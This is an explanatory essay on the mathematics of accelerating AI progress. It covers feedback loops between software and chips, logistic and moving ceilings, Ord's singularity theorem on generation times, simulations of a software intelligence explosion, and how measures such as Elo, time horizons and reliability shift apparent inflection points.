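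Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that growth speeds up substantially only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. For example, computers can invert matrices very fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come earlier, and so predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones has presented.

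### Feedback between parts

A part that could not sustain accelerating growth by itself may do so together with others. Better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips allow more software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such links as an innovation network, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth is super-exponential if the two kinds of feedback together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas.

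A simplified network with only software and chips shows how this works. Let a be the strength of software's feedback on itself: λ/β for software, times the percentage by which software research effort rises when software improves by 1%. Let b be the same for chips. The cross-effects are c, from chips to software research, and d, from software to chip research. If a and b are both below 1, neither loop is explosive alone, but the two together are explosive if

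c × d > (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Suppose a and b are both 0.7. Each loop falls short of the threshold by 0.3, so the right side is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If c and d are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the growth rate falls. If they are both 0.4, their product is 0.16 and the growth rate rises. In that second case, with β at 1 and both parts initially growing 50% a year, the growth rate would double in ten years, and both levels would reach infinity after 20.

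If software helps chip research but chips do not help software research, c is zero, so the product is zero too. A one-way effect, however strong, cannot turn two loops below the threshold into an explosion, because the gains in chips do not feed back into software.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* distinguishes three feedback loops that could operate after AI takes over AI research. It puts the chance of sustaining accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for greater chip production, and higher still when the loops work together. These figures are judgements supported by qualitative arguments.

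In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes singular within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. This is much sooner than in either of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, partly because the simulation begins with software research fully automated. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation spreads fast enough.

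### Reaching the parts that limit progress

Amdahl's law helps show what "fast enough" means. Suppose AI can speed up 90% of AI research and people do the rest at a fixed speed. λ/β is 1.5, so growth is super-exponential only if a 1% improvement in AI raises total research effort by more than two thirds of a percent. At first, a 1% improvement raises total effort by 0.9%. As AI gets faster, its tasks take up a shrinking share of the time, so further improvements matter less. Once AI does its tasks 4.5 times as fast as at the start, the effect has fallen to two thirds of a percent and growth is no longer super-exponential. At that point, research as a whole is only 3.3 times as fast.

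To keep the loop above the threshold, automation has to reach enough of the remaining tasks that the share of the original work AI cannot speed up roughly halves each time AI's speed doubles. That share can be at most 10% when AI is 4.5 times as fast, 5.3% when it is 9 times as fast, and 2.7% when it is 18 times as fast.

The condition for an upward bend on an ordinary axis is more general. The earlier formula for acceleration with one outside input extends to any number of parts:

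A″ = sum over all parts of (change in the speed of the whole per unit of the part) × (speed of the part)

The first factor is close to zero for a part that is already plentiful. For example, faster coding adds little if there aren't enough computers to run the finished programs. The second factor is zero for a part that nobody can improve, however much the other parts depend on it. Progress in the whole system speeds up only if gains reach the parts that limit further gains.

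## Where acceleration stops when feedback meets a limit

In the feedback equation A′ = kA^r, with r above 0, the curve bends upward for as long as the equation holds. A ceiling changes that. The simplest way to add one is to multiply the speed by the unused fraction of the ceiling, as in the logistic equation:

A′ = kA^r(1 − A/K)

At r = 1, this is the logistic equation. *A novel sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic waves* uses the same equation for the number of cases in an outbreak, with an exponent between 0 and 1 to allow for early growth that is slower than exponential.

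Write x for A/K again. The speed is proportional to x^r − x^(r+1). It is highest where the slope of this expression, rx^(r−1) − (r + 1)x^r, equals zero, which gives

x = r/(1 + r)

This is the inflection point. The stronger the feedback, the closer to the ceiling it lies.

Multiplying the speed by the change in speed per unit of level gives the acceleration:

A″ = k²K^(2r−1) · x^(2r−1) · (1 − x) · (r − (r + 1)x)

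The factor x^(2r−1) determines how acceleration begins. If r is above 1/2, this factor starts near zero and grows with the level, so acceleration climbs to a peak before the two brackets pull it down. At r = 1/2, the factor is 1 at every level, and acceleration declines from the start. Below 1/2, the factor itself shrinks as the level rises, so acceleration declines even faster. Setting the derivative to zero gives the level at the peak:

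x = r/(1 + r) · (1 − 1/√(r(2r + 1)))

The growth rate is kA^(r−1)(1 − A/K). It rises at first only if r is above 1, in which case it peaks when A/K = (r − 1)/r.

The table applies these formulas to systems that start at 1% of the ceiling with a growth rate of 10% a year. Percentages in the table are shares of the ceiling.

| r | Growth rate peaks at | Acceleration peaks at | Inflection point at | Years from acceleration peak to inflection point |
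|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | never positive | none | – |
| 0.5 | start | start | 33% | 111 |
| 1 | start | 21% | 50% | 13 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 36% | 60% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 46% | 67% | 0.15 |

Strong feedback lets acceleration last until the level is closer to the ceiling, but it also shortens the time between peak acceleration and the inflection point. At r = 2, the system takes 9.1 years to climb from 1% to 10% of the ceiling and just over one more year to reach the inflection point. Acceleration peaks only eight weeks before that point, so an observer with quarterly data could miss the whole interval.

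The growth rate peaks before acceleration does if r is between 1 and about 1.62, and after it if r is higher. In the second case, the curve keeps bending upward on a logarithmic axis for a while after its acceleration on an ordinary axis starts to fall.

With λ = 1, the central estimates of λ/β for different kinds of software gave values of r from 0.8 (chess) to 1.7 (logic-puzzle solvers). In this equation, those values would put the inflection point between 44% and 63% of the ceiling and peak acceleration between 14% and 40%.

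### Other ways of slowing down

All these percentages belong to one family of curves, in which the speed falls in proportion to the unused fraction of the ceiling. Nothing guarantees that AI would slow down like that. A more flexible version raises the bracket to a power s:

A′ = kA^r(1 − A/K)^s

Halfway to the ceiling, the bracket cuts the speed to 71% of its unrestrained value if s is 1/2, 50% if s is 1, and 25% if s is 2. Tsoularis traces this equation to Blumberg, who found the logistic's fixed inflection point too restrictive. Tsoularis gives the equation's inflection point as r/(r + s) of the ceiling.

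| r | s | Acceleration peaks at | Inflection point at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 21% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 12% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 46% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 31% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 19% | 33% |

Growth with exponential feedback and ordinary braking (r = 1, s = 1) has its inflection point at half the ceiling, and so does growth with much stronger feedback and earlier braking (r = 2, s = 2). The position of the inflection point alone therefore does not determine r.

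The two thresholds are more robust than the percentages because they don't change with s. Acceleration rises to a peak only if r is above 1/2, and the growth rate rises at first only if r is above 1. Both thresholds depend on how the curve behaves far below the ceiling, where the bracket is close to 1 for any s.

Ord suggests another form of braking that subtracts a small multiple of f(A)² from the feedback f(A). The subtracted term is negligible at first but eventually cancels the feedback. For r = 2, acceleration peaks at 52% of the ceiling and the inflection point comes at 71%. He adds that the braking could come from a system running out of room for improvement or from the strain of its own size and complexity. In the second case, progress could stop well before the system was near any optimum.

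### Limits on pace

Acceleration can also end because something limits how fast the level rises, even if nothing limits the level itself. If this speed, A′, has a maximum, the curve settles into a straight line. Ord distinguishes this from a maximum growth rate, A′/A, which makes the curve settle into an exponential. The level then keeps accelerating, but its growth rate stops rising.

Such limits are likely because some steps of AI research take time however clever the researcher is. Genewein and colleagues note that digital researchers running at superhuman speed would still have to run ever larger experiments and wait for results, and that nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips without limit. They consider feedback on quality another possible limit. A self-improving system needs evaluations that show whether a change has made it better, and nobody yet knows how to produce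 these quickly for abilities beyond the human level.

An equation like A′ = kA^r leaves out waiting times, because it assumes that every gain in capability immediately raises the speed of improvement. Ord therefore models improvement as separate rounds. In each round, an AI system helps produce a better system, which then starts the next round. He compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to cross the room. Those steps are too short for most listeners to notice, but a round of AI improvement can take months or years.

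The generation time is the time one round takes. If it stays fixed, the level cannot reach infinity at a finite date, because only finitely many rounds happen before any date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose the level starts at 1 and each one-year round adds the square of the current level. After each of the first five years, the level is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If growth were continuous instead, with A′ = A² where A is the level, the level would reach infinity after exactly one year.

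The doubling time cannot replace the generation time in this argument. In the fifth year of the example, the level doubles almost 11 times, or about once every 34 days on average, and the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero. Growth is therefore super-exponential, but the level is still finite at every date.

### Ord's singularity theorem

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the durations of successive rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the amounts they add. Ord proves that the level reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

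1. The durations T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, because it allows infinitely many rounds in a finite time.
2. The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

The proof has three cases. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so the level is finite at that date. If the second fails, the level stays below some bound even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and the level exceeds every finite value before that date.

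Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n of a year. The durations shrink toward zero, but their sum is infinite. It takes 12,367 rounds to get past year 10, and the number of completed rounds is still finite at every later date, so growth cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gain per round.

If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the durations add up to about 100.6 years, and the level reaches infinity at that date even if the nth round adds only 1/n. Ord uses this pair of examples to show how sharp the boundary is, but the second also shows how little the theorem predicts about the near future. After 13.5 years and a million rounds, the level has risen by only 14.4. After 50 years, about halfway to the singularity, it has risen by 69, and its graph up to that point looks much like a straight line.

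Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a faster route in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the work of doubling the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run on computers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The durations add up to four years. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later found that the total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double with each generation. It is finite if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but infinite if it is only n times as fast.

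Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process takes decades. Improving pretraining, the initial training of a model on large amounts of data, takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But the shortest loops improve only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

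### A loop that reaches its shortest round

Suppose each round adds one unit, the first takes 10 months, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum duration, infinitely many rounds would take a total of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 months, so the level would be infinite by then. Now suppose no round can take less than one month.

| Round | Duration (months) | Finishes in month | Speed (units per month) |
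|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 41.0 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 65.1 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 2.3 | 79.4 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 87.8 | 0.74 |
| 22 | 1.1 | 90.2 | 0.91 |
| 23 | 1.0 | 91.2 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 118.2 | 1.00 |

The first 22 rounds follow the singular path exactly. From the 23rd round on, which would have taken 0.98 months, every round takes one month. The level then rises in a straight line, apart from the small steps between rounds. In month 100, when the level would have reached infinity on the singular path, the system has completed 31 rounds.

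Acceleration is strongest just before the rounds reach their minimum length and zero afterwards, when the curve becomes a straight line. Because acceleration never becomes negative, the curve has no inflection point, even though it has permanently stopped bending upward. It is impossible to tell from the first 22 rounds what the minimum will be. If it were a quarter of a month instead of one month, the line would be four times as steep but would begin only about eight months later.

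The same minimum has a different effect if rounds multiply the level instead. If each round raises the level by 10%, starting from 1 and with the same durations, the level is 8.1 after 22 rounds. By then, growth has sped up from 10% in ten months to 10% every month, and it stays at that rate as long as nothing else limits it. The curve bends upward for 90 months on a logarithmic axis and then becomes straight, but on an ordinary axis its acceleration keeps increasing.

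Progress can still be fast when its pace is limited. Ord notes that if AI sped up research tenfold without changing the shape of the progress curve, the world would get a decade of human-speed progress every year. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks.

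### How much retraining would slow the loop

One lower limit on generation time is the length of a training run. Some gains need only a better scaffold or a short extra round of training, but others require training a new model from scratch, which can take months. Tom Davidson estimates the effect in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If the first training run lasts 100 days, retraining roughly triples the length of a software intelligence explosion, which then lasts more than ten months unless he assumes very extreme values. If the first run lasts 30 days, retraining about doubles the explosion's length, to more than seven months.

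According to Forethought's summary, he tentatively concludes that retraining would not stop software progress from accelerating. That is compatible with Ord's argument, because developers can use more efficient algorithms to shorten each training run. As long as the runs keep getting shorter, the growth rate can keep rising. Once they reach a minimum length, growth becomes exponential if each round of the loop multiplies the level by the same factor.

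### Phases of an intelligence explosion

Ord combines the two kinds of limit, first on pace and then on level, into a sequence of phases that he finds plausible.

In phase 0, people do all the research and capability grows exponentially at human speed. In phase 1, AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls towards machine speed, so growth is super-exponential. In phase 2, the generation time has reached its minimum, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate. In phase 3, capability gets close enough to a ceiling for the growth rate to fall. The curve then passes its inflection point and flattens, like the upper part of a logistic.

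The end of acceleration can therefore mean several different points, and they can be far apart. If the loop that raises the level by 10% per round has a ceiling of 1,000, its growth rate stops rising in month 90, when the level is less than 1% of the ceiling. If the curve is logistic from then on, acceleration peaks in about month 127, at a level of 211, and speed peaks in about month 141, at a level of 500. A forecaster who assumed the system was near its ceiling when the growth rate stopped rising would underestimate the ceiling by a factor of more than 100.

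Phase 1 has its own turning point, because the growth rate climbs from one constant value to another and its rise must slow down before it stops. A hyperbola fitted to the early part of the phase would predict a singularity but stop matching the data before phase 2 began.

The sequence depends on each round multiplying the level by about the same factor. If the gains per round shrink, growth can slow before the generation time reaches its minimum.

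### Kinds of ceiling

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling at which the level could flatten, and they lie at very different heights.

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could not predict some chaotic systems, and could lose a game in which the other side starts with a big enough advantage.
- Resources limit how much intelligence anyone can run. The solar system has only one star.
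- The type of hardware may limit performance. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The type of algorithm may do the same. The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible program for the same computer.
- Training data may lack the information needed for some skills, especially where people's knowledge is hard to put into words.
- The AI that starts the process may have flaws that stop the ascent before any of these limits.

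Ord warns that an intelligence explosion could level off far short of an all-knowing system, and that different explosions may end at different levels. People who discuss these explosions often imagine an all-knowing system because they assume that only the first kind of limit would stop one.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the physical limits in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute. Its publisher, Forethought, calls it a rough research note.

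| Source of progress | Room for improvement (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| Software | about 12 |
| Chip technology, current type of chip | about 2 |
| Chip technology, conventional physical limit | about 6 |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production, using all the sun's energy | about 14 |

The chip-technology figure is based on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. If each calculation erases about ten bits, the limit allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do more calculations per joule than this.

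The software figure is less certain. Learning over a human lifetime takes the brain about 10²⁴ calculations. Forethought compares this with an assumed 10²⁹ for training GPT-6, which did not yet exist. If each calculation were equally useful in both, matching the brain would improve efficiency by five orders of magnitude. The other seven are a guess at how far software could surpass the brain, and the actual number might be anywhere from four to ten.

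### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

The guess of four to ten orders of magnitude comes from Davidson and Houlden, whose *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) simulates what happens after AI systems become able to do all AI research. The results depend mainly on three quantities: how much full automation initially speeds up software progress, the value of λ/β, and how far software is from its ceiling. They assign each quantity a range and run the simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges.

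The distance to the ceiling consists of the gap between the first fully automated AI researchers and the learning efficiency of the human brain, and the gap between the brain and the best possible software. Davidson and Houlden estimate the second gap by combining separate guesses. For example, they think better data could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, and a fundamentally better learning algorithm could contribute another factor of 3 to 30. The total is 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, but they reduce the upper end to 10 because some gains may overlap.

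In the results, a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time. A year of progress at the recent pace is roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency.

Growth can slow long before software reaches its ceiling, because λ/β is unlikely to stay the same as software improves. Davidson considers it quite plausible that λ/β will already be below 1 when AI takes over the research. Even if it starts above 1, he thinks there is a good chance it will fall below 1 somewhere in the next ten orders of magnitude.

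Suppose λ is 1, the ceiling is 12 orders of magnitude away, and λ/β falls by 0.125 with each order of magnitude, from 1.5 at the start to zero at the ceiling. The local feedback exponent, r = 1 + λ − β, falls as λ/β falls.

| Orders of magnitude gained | λ/β | r | Growth rate (start = 1) | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1 | |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 5.7 | growth rate peaks |
| 6.3 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 2.2 | acceleration peaks |
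| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | speed peaks |

The inflection point comes at 0.01% of the ceiling, four orders of magnitude below it. With a constant r of 1.33 and the simple bracket (1 − A/K), it would have come at 57%. It comes much earlier here because returns decline with each order of magnitude, which slows growth all the way up, while the bracket hardly affects growth until the level is within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

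On the forum LessWrong, a reader asked why a better learning algorithm could contribute a factor of 3 to 30 and not 300 or 3 million, since the known laws of physics barely constrain the answer. The reader also worried that a 40-page paper full of formal statistics would make people overestimate the evidence behind it. Davidson conceded the first point, calling the estimate of this factor especially ungrounded and saying that the range should have been much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions. He defended the model as a way to make its assumptions visible and promised to add more caveats.

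This criticism weakens the 20% figure more than the 60% figure. Three years of progress would take about three orders of magnitude, which is less than even the lowest estimate of the distance from the brain to the ceiling, so whether the simulated explosion gets that far depends mainly on λ/β and the initial speed-up. Ten years of progress also requires a high ceiling, so an error in the estimated ceiling directly affects the 20% figure. The values of λ/β and the initial speed-up are also uncertain. According to the reader, half of the inputs to the speed-up estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess.

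### Ceilings that move

A common objection to forecasts based on a ceiling is that ceilings move. The airspeed record passed the limit of propeller planes once engineers had jets. Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts in AI, such as new architectures or training methods, to arise in response to the current approach reaching its ceiling. They also name something that could counter most of the bottlenecks they list. If developers run out of human-written text for training, for instance, AI systems may be able to generate useful data through simulations and practice.

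A higher ceiling can restart acceleration at once. A logistic system at level 80 with a ceiling of 100 has passed its inflection point, and its growth rate has fallen to a fifth of k. If a new method raises the ceiling to 1,000, the system is at only 8% of the ceiling. Its growth rate jumps to 92% of k, and the curve bends upward again.

The ceiling can also rise steadily. Suppose it grows at a constant rate m, while the level follows the logistic equation with early growth rate k. The level's share of the ceiling, x, then changes according to

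x′ = x(k − m − kx)

This is itself a logistic equation, with a ceiling of 1 − m/k. If m is 30% of k, the level settles at 70% of the moving ceiling and then grows at the same rate as the ceiling.

Whether such a curve has an inflection point depends on how fast the ceiling rises. With g for the level's growth rate, differentiation gives

A″ = A(2g² − (k + m)g + km)

If m is greater than (3 − 2√2)k, or about 17% of k, the bracket is positive for every value of g, so acceleration never becomes negative. For a system that initially doubles every year, a ceiling that rises by about 13% a year is enough to keep the curve bending upward. If the ceiling rises more slowly than that, a system that starts far below it goes through two inflection points. Its progress slows for a while, then speeds up again as the ceiling keeps rising.

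The objection is right that acceleration can continue under a rising ceiling, even one that rises far more slowly than the system first grew. But the growth rate still falls from nearly k to m, and someone has to keep raising the ceiling. Genewein and colleagues regard true paradigm shifts as nearly impossible to predict, so a forecast can't assume that a new method will arrive just as the old one runs out. A physical limit, such as the sun's energy output, can't be raised.

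### Ceilings that are far away

Another objection is that the ceiling may be too far away to matter for decades. The logistic equation gives this some support. If software efficiency keeps growing threefold a year and its ceiling is 12 orders of magnitude away, acceleration peaks after about 24 years and speed peaks a little over a year later. Until a few years before those peaks, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential.

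This holds only if growth stays at threefold a year and nothing slows it earlier. Feedback could make the system reach the ceiling sooner. In the example with r = 2, the level rose tenfold in the first 9.1 years, then covered most of the remaining distance to the ceiling in little more than a year. The time to the ceiling at today's pace is therefore a poor guide to how long a system with strong feedback would take.

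Weaker limits could also end the acceleration first. In the case where λ/β fell steadily from 1.5, the growth rate stopped rising after a third of the orders of magnitude, and speed peaked after two thirds. A minimum generation time can stop the growth rate from rising at any level, even when the system is not near a ceiling. Forethought says that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches the physical limits.

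A forecast of the next few years therefore often depends less on the height of the ultimate ceiling than on how λ/β changes as software improves and how short a round of improvement can become. Both can be measured while AI is still far from any physical limit.

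## How the choice of measure moves or removes an inflection point

Measuring the same progress on a different scale can move an inflection point to another date or remove it, even if both scales rank every level of capability in the same order.

Suppose the radius of a round patch of mould follows the logistic curve from the worked example, with millimetres in place of points and days in place of years. The radius grows fastest on day 5, when it is 50 millimetres. The area is proportional to the square of the radius, so it grows fastest on day 6, when the radius is 66.7 millimetres. Between those days, radius growth is slowing while area growth is still speeding up, and both measures are correct.

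### How bending the scale changes acceleration

Let A be one measure and B = h(A) another, which rises whenever A does. The slope h′(A) is an exchange rate: the number of points of B that one point of A is worth at that level. Differentiating twice gives

B′ = h′(A) · A′
B″ = h′(A) · A″ + h″(A) · (A′)²

The first term of B″ converts A's acceleration to the new scale. The second term comes from the scale's curvature and is present even when A rises in a straight line.

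At A's inflection point the first term is zero, so B″ has the sign of h″. If the scale bends upward, as squaring does, B is still accelerating and any inflection point comes later. If the scale bends downward, B is already decelerating. For the logarithm, the formula reduces to B″ = g′, the change in A's growth rate. On a logistic curve the growth rate always falls, so its logarithm has no inflection point.

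Changing the scale of a measure, while keeping all scores in the same order, can turn any rising curve into any other rising curve. For example, we could score each AI system by the date on which the best system first reached its level. The systems would stay in the same order, but the best score plotted over time would be a straight line. Nobody would use such a scale, but the ranking of the systems gives no reason to prefer another, so the reason for rejecting it has to come from what the numbers mean.

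### Elo points and winning odds

In chess's Elo rating system, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a program starts at 2,000 and gains 100 points a year. The percentages below are its expected scores, counting a draw as half a win.

| Year | Elo rating | Odds against a 2,400 player | Score against a 2,400 player | Score against a 2,800 player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
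| 2 | 2,200 | 0.3 | 24% | 3% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 6 | 2,600 | 3.2 | 76% | 24% |
| 8 | 2,800 | 10 | 91% | 50% |

The rating rises in a straight line, while the odds grow exponentially, by about 78% a year. The expected score follows a logistic curve whose inflection point comes when the program is as strong as its opponent, which happens in year 4 against the weaker player and year 8 against the stronger one.

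Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, which is defined so that the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. Papers that contrast "linear" progress in chess with exponential progress elsewhere may therefore only be comparing the logarithm of one quantity with the level of another. He thinks it is unclear whether Elo or strength better describes progress in chess.

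Strength has a true zero, at which a player always loses, and doubling it doubles the odds of beating any opponent. But Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, doubts that winning odds measure skill even in chess. The best programs never lose to a human, largely because they never make a clear mistake. That makes their odds infinite, but few people would call them infinitely better. Odds also depend on how reliably a contest detects differences. If Alice is 10% more productive than Bob, an employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire her, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose her much less consistently.

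### The time horizon and its logarithm

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists rounded time horizons for five models: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The table divides the total rise into steps, measured first in minutes and then in doublings.

| Step | Minutes gained | Share of total | Doublings gained | Share of total |
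|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 3.5 | 0.5% | 3.0 | 29% |
| GPT-4 to o1 | 36 | 5% | 3.3 | 32% |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 140 | 19% | 2.2 | 21% |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 540 | 75% | 2.0 | 19% |

The last step, which took six months, accounted for three quarters of all the progress measured in minutes, but it was the smallest of the four steps in doublings.

The choice matters even more for an inflection point. Suppose the horizon starts near one second and can double at most 20 times, to 291 hours, with the number of doublings following a logistic curve. On the logarithmic scale, progress is fastest after ten doublings, at a horizon of 17 minutes. On the ordinary scale, the rescaling formula puts the inflection point at about 115 hours. If the fastest pace is 2.5 doublings a year, this second point comes more than five years after the first. A forecaster who correctly saw the doublings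 begin to slow at 17 minutes could still badly underestimate how many hours the horizon would eventually reach.

Lewis thinks the ordinary scale gives absurd results if we read it as capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719, so a single version update would count as a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. (He concedes that Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its error range wide, but any quantity that more than doubles has this property.)

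He suggests that the exponential comes from how long tasks take people. As tasks get harder, the time a person needs may grow exponentially, and a less able person may take a constant multiple of the time an abler one needs. Psychologists' models of test-taking often assume this. If so, steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the time horizon. METR's data fit this reading, since each additional 6% of its tasks that a model solves corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The data fit equally well with the opposite reading, that the exponential reflects real growth in what models can do. Employers pay for hours, and a system that can replace twice as many hours of work may well be worth twice as much.

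### When one measure reaches infinity and another reaches 100%

Engineers often describe reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose two systems both start with 10 errors per 100 steps. The first makes 2 fewer errors each year, while the second halves its errors each year.

| Year | First system: reliability | Steps between failures | Second system: reliability | Steps between failures |
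|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 | 95% | 20 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 | 97.5% | 40 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 | 98.8% | 80 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 | 99.4% | 160 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite | 99.7% | 320 |

The first system's reliability rises in a straight line, but the number of steps between its failures follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity in year 5. The second system's reliability is approaching a ceiling, while the number of steps between its failures is growing exponentially, with no ceiling.

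Ord compares the infinity in year 5 to a coordinate singularity in physics, which exists only because of how something is measured. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates removes it. Similarly, a system can stop making mistakes without anything impossible happening.

Ord adds that the time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of any length that resemble those in the benchmark. A system with an infinite horizon could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computation.

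An AI could have an infinite 50% horizon without being perfect. If it succeeded at more than half the tasks of every length, its success rate would never fall to 50%. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) accepts that artificial general intelligence would probably have an infinite horizon, so growth in the horizon would eventually become super-exponential. But this is little help in predicting when. In a forecast by the AI Futures Project that relies on such growth, changing a single parameter for how sharply the curve bends moves the arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

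### Does general capability have a natural scale?

Chess odds and error rates measure something definite, but Lewis argues that general capability has no natural vertical axis. A score can show how much better one system is than another only if it is proportional to the thing it measures and that thing is proportional to what we care about. Sprint times nearly meet both conditions for running speed. They don't meet the second for footballing ability, although faster players are better, other things being equal. Similarly, a benchmark score can show which model is better at mathematics without showing by how much.

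The ECI has this problem too, because its formula determines the size of its units. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis accepts that replacing the S-shaped formula with the same new formula for every benchmark would barely change the broad trend. He objects mainly to the assumption that all benchmarks, from chess puzzles to science questions, share the same curve shape. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would establish the order of the models but not the distances between them.

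This matters for the apparent speed-up in 2024 in both the ECI and the time horizon. Lewis suspects a shared artefact, in which case the agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation. Models trained to reason arrived at about the same time as a wave of benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. METR's task suite is divided in a similar way. Roughly the easiest quarter of its tasks are single software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks that need many correct actions in a row. If success on a single action rises from 90% to 95%, success on a chain of ten rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress would therefore look faster once models moved on to the longer tasks, and the horizon's trend does steepen around that point.

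Under the rescaling formula, B′ = h′(A) · A′, a smooth change of scale can bend a curve gradually, but a rescaling can create a sudden break in the curve's speed only if the exchange rate h′ changes suddenly. Such a change occurs at a particular level on the scale, so developers who reach that level at different times should show the break at different times. If the break came instead from a new training method spreading through the industry, it should appear at about the same date for developers at different levels.

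Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may separate models more sharply, in which case the ECI's slope parameter already corrects for them and the speed-up is real. WeirdML, a benchmark with a shallow slope, shows no speed-up, as his explanation predicts, but one benchmark is weak evidence. One commenter replied that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with his general point.

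### Scales tied to something that matters

The best reply to Lewis is to measure something that matters in its own right. Lizka Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, distrusts curves of scores on mixed collections of problems. If a model suddenly solves 60 more of FrontierMath's 300 problems, its mathematical ability may have jumped, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required. She has fewer doubts about measures with natural units, such as time horizons, the time people save by using AI, and the profits AI agents make.

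Human working time is the most developed of these, but METR warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs half as many human interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. To convert horizons into labour saved, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest themselves.

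Measuring inputs in money puts different kinds on one scale. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, a figure METR considers very uncertain. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

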